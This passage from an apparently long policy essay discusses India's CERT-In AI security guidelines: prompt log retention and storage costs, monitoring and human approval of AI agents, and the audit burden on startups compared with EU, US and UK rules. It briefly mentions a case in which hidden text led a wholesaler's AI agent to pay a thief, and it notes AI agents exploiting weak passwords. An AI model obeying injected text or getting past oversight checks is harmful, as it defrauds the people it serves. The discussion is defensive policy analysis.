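So the two sets of rules conflict more over what to put in a log than over how long to keep it. A company can reduce the risk by replacing names and account numbers with codes before storing the prompts. But permanently removing those details can destroy evidence. In the wholesaler's case, the thief's account number was in the hidden text, and the police would want it. A better method is to store the key to the codes separately, require two people to approve its use, and log each use. The company should also avoid collecting sensitive details, since a year of stolen chatbot logs may reveal more than a stolen customer database.

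### What it costs to keep everything

Storage costs grow with use, and for agents they can grow faster than the number of tasks. Many agents work in steps, and at each step the model receives the whole conversation so far. If the company logs the full input, it stores the beginning of the conversation again at every step.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, each step adds 4 kilobytes of text (about 650 words), and storage costs 2 rupees per gigabyte per month, with no compression. A task with 20 steps then contains 80 kilobytes of new text, but its full inputs total 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840 kilobytes because each step's input includes all the earlier text.

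| Method | Logs per day | Logs after 180 days | Storage cost per month after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, full input each time | 8.4 GB | 1,512 GB | 3,024 rupees |
| 20 steps, new text only | 0.8 GB | 144 GB | 288 rupees |
| 40 steps, full input each time | 32.8 GB | 5,904 GB | 11,808 rupees |
| 40 steps, new text only | 1.6 GB | 288 GB | 576 rupees |

Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the storage needed if the company keeps the full input at each step, but only doubles it if the company keeps just the new text. Keeping just the new text loses no information as long as the company can put the conversation back together in order.

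On these assumptions, even the most wasteful method costs less than 12,000 rupees a month, so storage cost is a weak excuse for a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day. Making the logs searchable can cost much more. If a monitoring service charges 200 rupees per gigabyte for this, the first method costs about 50,000 rupees a month. A company could keep the last 30 days searchable and store the rest more cheaply. Scanned documents, audio and video would raise all these figures considerably.

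### Monitoring and human oversight

Unless someone monitors logs as they are recorded, they help only after the damage is done. In its May 2026 blueprint, CERT-In advised organisations to monitor who uses their AI systems, what prompts the systems receive, how the models respond, and which other programs connect to them. At the wholesaler, monitoring software could raise an alert when a supplier's bank details change a few minutes before a payment.

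Even good monitoring will miss some attacks, partly because attacks are rare and false alarms are common. Suppose one of the agent's 10,000 daily tasks is an attack, and the software detects 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. It will produce about 100 false alarms a day and usually one real one. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, an employee would spend more than eight hours a day checking them. After a few weeks, the employee may well stop looking carefully.

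Fixed limits are often more reliable. The wholesaler could hold every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours and call the supplier on a known number. This would have stopped the theft even if nobody had recognised the hidden text, and it would add work only when bank details change.

Human oversight works best when it is similarly selective. CERT-In's blueprint recommends human approval for critical actions, not for everything an AI system does. An employee asked to approve all 10,000 of the wholesaler's tasks would click "yes" without reading, but would have time to properly check 20 a day that involve new bank details, provided the screen shows where the new details came from. The employee also needs the authority to stop the agent and a manager who won't complain about the delay. Changes to the safeguards should need a second person's approval too, because an engineer at the wholesaler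 removed a good safeguard for speed.

### How well organisations monitor AI in practice

IBM's 2025 study adds to the discouraging evidence from the intrusions that AI companies disclosed to CERT-In, which no victim had noticed. Of the 600 organisations in the study, all of which had suffered data breaches, 13% had experienced a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had. Among those with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems. The 97% is based on only about 78 organisations, and companies that have had a breach are probably worse protected than average. The 8% is better evidence of poor logging, because an organisation with good logs should usually be able to find out whether its AI systems were breached.

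A company can keep good logs and still fail to detect an attack. In August 2025, attackers used access credentials stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot service, to read the records of hundreds of its customers. One was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with an experienced security team. Cloudflare wrote in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) that the attackers had taken data between 12 and 17 August, and that it learned of the problem from its suppliers on 23 August. It then used its logs to reconstruct the intrusion day by day and identify the stolen data, and it replaced 104 exposed access tokens. A company without those logs would have had to assume that the attackers had taken everything.

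CERT-In could measure how well Indian organisations can trace the actions of their AI agents by adding an exercise to its audits. The auditor would pick one action that an AI agent took five months earlier and ask staff to explain, from their records, what the agent did, what prompted it, which model version it used and who had approved its permissions. Empanelled auditors already send CERT-In information about every audit, so CERT-In could publish the share of organisations that managed this within a day.

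## The same requirements for startups and large firms

Startups and other small firms that run systems in CERT-In's two highest risk tiers, high-risk and critical, must meet the same standard as everyone else, without exemptions, Hindustan Times reported. A startup has less money than a bank to spend on audits, logs and monitoring.

A startup's high-risk credit model therefore needs to be audited as deeply, as often and as independently as a bank's. The bank will usually pay more in total because it runs more systems.

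### A startup with only low-risk or moderate-risk systems

The no-exemption rule does not affect a 15-person startup if its only AI product is a low- or moderate-tier chatbot that helps students plan their revision. But the startup is still subject to the reporting deadline, the log rules and the nine audit domains, which apply in every tier, according to Business Standard.

The audit should be lighter, and the startup may be able to do much of it itself, since how independent CERT-In expects the auditor to be also depends on the tier. But CERT-In's 2025 audit guidelines already call for every company to have an outside cybersecurity audit at least once a year, Business Standard reported. It would probably be cheapest to have the same auditors check the chatbot during that audit.

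A startup's system can also move to a higher tier without any change to the software. If a college starts using the chatbot's records to decide who gets a scholarship, the system affects people's lives much more and may become high-risk. Startups often find new uses for their products, so they should check the tier before signing a customer with a new use, so that they can include the cost of the audit in the price.

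### Indian rules that ease the load

In September 2025 CERT-In published a much shorter list of security measures for small firms, *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)*. It contains 45 recommendations under 15 headings, such as backups, passwords and staff training. A firm without a security department could manage most of them, for example locking an account after three to five failed logins. Small firms "may" have an empanelled auditor check the controls once a year, though one of the 45 recommendations is a yearly outside assessment of the most important systems.

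These controls don't exempt firms from the November guidelines. CERT-In calls the controls a minimum and tells firms to add whatever their own risks require. It does not mention AI in them, and it keeps the six-hour deadline and the requirement to store logs for 180 days. It also recommends that small firms follow its other guidelines, which would now include those on AI audits.

The 2022 Directions gave small firms more time to meet the same requirements. CERT-In postponed all of the Directions for MSMEs by about three months, but gave cloud and VPN companies extra time only for checking customers' details, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delaying the inevitable implementation of CERT-In's cybersecurity directions gets a piecemeal extension*. The delay was meant to let MSMEs build the capacity to comply. The government promised that they would not bear the burden "until they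 are ready", KNN India reported. Three months is enough to write an incident plan and choose someone to call CERT-In, but probably not to hire a security specialist.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act goes furthest, because the government can exempt startups from parts of it altogether. Under section 17(3), published on India Code, it can free them from:

- giving people a notice that explains how the company will use their data;
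- making sure that data are accurate and complete before using them for a decision about someone;
- erasing data that the company no longer needs;
- telling people, on request, what data the company holds about them;
- the extra audits and impact assessments for companies whose data processing is especially risky.

The list of possible exemptions leaves out the duties to protect personal data with reasonable safeguards and to report breaches. Parliament was therefore willing to spare startups some paperwork and customer requests, but it did not let the government use this power to lower the standard of security. The government must also consider the volume and nature of the data, so a startup with millions of medical records has a weak claim to an exemption. The section is therefore closer to CERT-In's position on security than it first appears.

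For the first five years, a second, much wider power lets the government exempt any class of companies from any provision of the Act, including the security duties. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, notes that the Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the Act's exemptions, though the main concern there is the state's own use of data.

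### Small firms under EU law

The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity mostly excludes small firms. It covers sectors such as energy, health and transport, and generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and total assets. It also covers some smaller companies that many others depend on, such as those that run the internet's address system or are a country's only provider of an essential service. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would further reduce the compliance burden, including for a new category of "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger than small and medium firms.

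NIS2 still affects many of the firms it excludes. A hospital that falls under the directive must consider the security of its direct suppliers, so a ten-person software company may have to answer the hospital's security questionnaire to keep its contract.

The AI Act takes a different approach and is a better comparison for the November guidelines. A high-risk system must meet the same requirements for accuracy, security and human oversight whoever makes it. Small firms get help with the cost of compliance instead. They can fill in a simpler form for their technical documents, pay lower fees for official assessments and use "regulatory sandboxes", where they test a system under a regulator's supervision, usually for free.

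Small and medium firms also face smaller fines. A large company that breaks the main high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium firm, the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The Digital Omnibus extends several of these concessions to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff.

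CERT-In could do most of this without relaxing its standards. For example, a shorter form doesn't make a system less secure if the auditor runs the same tests.

### The case for uniform requirements

The main reason for ignoring a company's size is that the harm depends on the system. Even a small company can hold a lot of data, since AI lets a few people serve millions of users.

Small firms' security also seems to be worse. In Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026), an unnamed senior official called the preparedness of Indian companies, especially MSMEs, "very weak". The official gave no figures but said that some firms stored passwords in plain text and most had never changed their systems' default passwords. AI agents exploited weaknesses of this kind in the October incidents.

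A 2021 survey by Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, had similar findings. It covered more than 3,700 business and IT leaders at small and medium businesses in 14 Asia-Pacific markets. In India, 74% said their company had suffered a cyber incident in the past year, and 62% of those put the cost at more than 3.5 crore (35 million) rupees. These can't have been typical Indian MSMEs, most of which are micro enterprises with yearly turnover of at most 10 crore rupees. The survey is therefore better evidence that attacks on smaller companies are common than of their usual cost.

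But many small firms would do better to start with CERT-In's 15 controls and have the AI audit later. A company that has never changed its default passwords should change them first, which costs almost nothing. If it spends its whole security budget on a nine-domain audit, it may have no money left to fix what the auditors find.

Attackers also use small suppliers to reach large customers. In July 2024, a ransomware attack on C-Edge Technologies, which ran banking systems for small Indian banks, left customers of nearly 300 banks unable to use some payment services. CloudSEK, an Indian security company, traced the attack to a badly configured server at one of C-Edge's suppliers, Brontoo Technology Solutions. If CERT-In exempted small suppliers, the banks would have to find such weaknesses themselves.

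Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 30% of the breaches it studied involved a third party, double the previous year's share. Many of these third parties were large software companies, so the figure supports checking suppliers in general more than checking small ones.

A third argument is that companies would change their size or structure to qualify for an exemption. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50, the size at which many additional labour rules begin to apply. An Indian lender could similarly move its credit model to a subsidiary with eight staff.

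Careful drafting would prevent most of this splitting. The EU generally counts the staff and turnover of parent companies and subsidiaries when deciding whether a firm is small. CERT-In could do the same, or base any relief on the number of people a system affects, which the lender could not reduce by setting up a subsidiary. The risk that firms will split is therefore a weak reason to refuse small firms any relief, though it is a good reason to avoid a simple headcount limit.

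### How much more an audit costs a small firm

The strongest argument against uniform requirements is that much of an audit's cost is fixed. An auditor needs about as long to test a chatbot with 1,000 users as the same chatbot with a million. A large company can spread that cost over far more sales.

Indian audit firms usually quote a price for each job, so there are few public figures. Clearer estimates are available from the US, where the Department of Defense requires suppliers of any size that handle certain sensitive information to have a security certificate, usually from an outside assessor. In its 2024 rule on the scheme, the department estimated that the assessment and related paperwork would cost a small company $104,670 over three years and a larger one $117,768. The small company would pay 89% as much, although it might have a hundredth of the revenue. The estimates leave out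 the cost of the security measures, because suppliers already had to have them.

Prices for a simpler British certificate, Cyber Essentials, show a similar pattern. In 2025 the basic version cost £320 before tax for an organisation with fewer than 10 staff and £600 for one with 250 or more. That is about £36 per employee for a firm of nine and £2.40 for a firm of 250. Few companies would notice the fee, which is low partly because the applicant fills in a questionnaire and an assessor only checks the answers.

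*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), prepared for the European Commission, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system consists of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. The estimate predates the EU's final AI law, which lets the smallest firms use a simpler version.

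This example compares two invented Indian companies, using assumed costs. The startup has a yearly revenue of 5 crore (50 million) rupees and one high-risk system. The large company has a yearly revenue of 5,000 crore rupees and 20 such systems. The startup's audit takes three people two weeks at 20,000 rupees per person per day, which comes to 6 lakh (600,000) rupees, plus 1 lakh for the re-test. Each audit at the large company takes longer because its systems connect to more of its other software.

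| Yearly cost | Startup | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 7 lakh | 200 lakh (10 lakh per system) |
| Staff time to prepare evidence | 3 lakh | 80 lakh (4 lakh per system) |
| Monitoring, including nights | 10 lakh | 200 lakh |
| Total | 20 lakh | 480 lakh |
| Share of revenue | 4% | 0.1% |

The large company spends 24 times as much in total, but the startup spends about 40 times as large a share of its revenue. If the startup's profit before these costs is 10% of revenue, the costs take 40% of that profit. Halving every cost in the table would still leave the startup paying 2% of its revenue. With a revenue of 50 crore, however, it would pay only 0.4%, so the problem mainly affects very small companies.

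Some of this cost is not new, because the startup should already have had some monitoring and CERT-In already asked for a yearly security audit. But small firms also have other rules to follow. TeamLease RegTech, which sells compliance software, estimated in 2025 that a typical small manufacturer in India faced more than 1,450 legal obligations a year and spent 13 to 17 lakh rupees on them. TeamLease RegTech benefits if compliance looks difficult, and a software startup has fewer obligations than a factory. Still, the startup in the example would spend more on securing one AI system than the manufacturer's estimated spending on all its legal obligations.

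A defender of the uniform rule could reply that a company that can't afford to check a dangerous product should not sell it. This argument is persuasive for a system that sets drug doses, but less so for systems near the boundary between moderate and high risk, where two careful assessors might disagree and the wrong classification could cost the startup most of its profit.

Auditors who understand AI are scarce, so money alone would not solve the problem. If demand rises suddenly, they will probably serve banks first, since a bank can offer 20 audits and a startup only one. A startup that waits six months for its audit may lose the customer who asked for it.

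### What happened to small firms under Europe's privacy law

Nobody has yet measured how AI audits affect startups. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and, like CERT-In's guidelines, applies to companies of every size.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The loss of existing apps may not matter much if hardly anyone used them, but the fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. The study did not put a value on the privacy people gained.

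Investment fell as well. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States before and after the law took effect. The EU companies made 17.6% fewer deals with investors each week than expected from the comparison, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

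*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) covered companies in 61 countries. It found that companies affected by the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as large a share of their profits, while there was no significant effect on the largest ones.

The GDPR also changed which suppliers companies used. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside firms that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU, and the market had become 17% more concentrated because websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers. The number of suppliers they used had recovered by the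 end of 2018.

The November guidelines will probably do less damage than the GDPR did. The GDPR restricted what companies could do with data, which threatened apps that made money by tracking their users. A security audit doesn't stop a startup from selling its product. The GDPR also applied to nearly every company that handled personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, whereas CERT-In's strictest requirements apply to two risk tiers and have no penalty of their own.

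The reasons behind the effects carry over better. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms under any law. The study of websites may be the most relevant, because a cautious bank that needs an audited AI system could well choose a large supplier that already has a certificate over a startup that has promised to get one. But an audit could also help a startup with no reputation convince the bank that its product is safe. Which effect is stronger will depend largely on how much an audit costs and how long it takes to get one.

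### Ways to share the cost

A subsidy would lower the price of an audit without changing the standard. India already subsidises certification through the government's ZED scheme, which certifies the quality of small manufacturers. The state pays 80% of the cost for micro enterprises, 60% for small ones and 50% for medium ones. The startup in the example could count as a micro enterprise, and an 80% subsidy would cut its audit bill from 7 lakh to 1.4 lakh rupees.

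For 1,000 such startups, the subsidy would cost the government 56 crore rupees a year. In return, the government could choose the auditors, so they would no longer be tempted to please a paying client. Auditors might raise their prices once the government paid most of the bill, so the scheme would need a fixed fee for each type of audit.

However, the startup spends more on monitoring, especially at night, than on audit fees. It could share this monitoring with other firms, as smaller financial firms can through SEBI's shared centres. In the table, a similar centre for AI systems is assumed to reduce the startup's monitoring cost by 70%.

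| Help for the startup | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 lakh | 4.0% |
| 80% subsidy for the outside audit | 14.4 lakh | 2.9% |
| Shared monitoring centre | 13 lakh | 2.6% |
| Both | 7.4 lakh | 1.5% |

A shared centre would also have specialists whom no single startup could hire. But its access to many companies' systems would make it an attractive target for attackers, so CERT-In would have to hold it to the standards for a critical system.

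Companies could also share test equipment and results. Since 2023 the EU and its member states have funded four networks of facilities where companies can test AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities under realistic conditions. An Indian version could keep test sets in Indian languages, which are expensive for each startup to build and useful to all of them. Sharing one audit among customers would especially help a startup that sells the same hiring tool to 40 employers, because it might otherwise have to answer the same questions 40 times.

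Later deadlines are the cheapest way to help companies comply. The Press Information Bureau reported that the government published the rules under the data protection Act on 14 November 2025, after consultations in seven cities that included startups and MSMEs. The Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, which gives companies of every size 18 months to prepare. The US Department of Defense is introducing its certificates in stages over three years so that assessment capacity can grow with demand.

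The November guidelines have no starting date, so CERT-In could still set different dates for different firms. A reasonable schedule would allow no delay for critical systems, because a power network needs secure software now, even from a small supplier. Small firms could have an extra year for high-risk systems if they first put the 15 basic controls in place and had an outsider check them. That would deal with default passwords and exposed credentials early, leaving auditors fewer simple faults to spend time on in the first AI audit.
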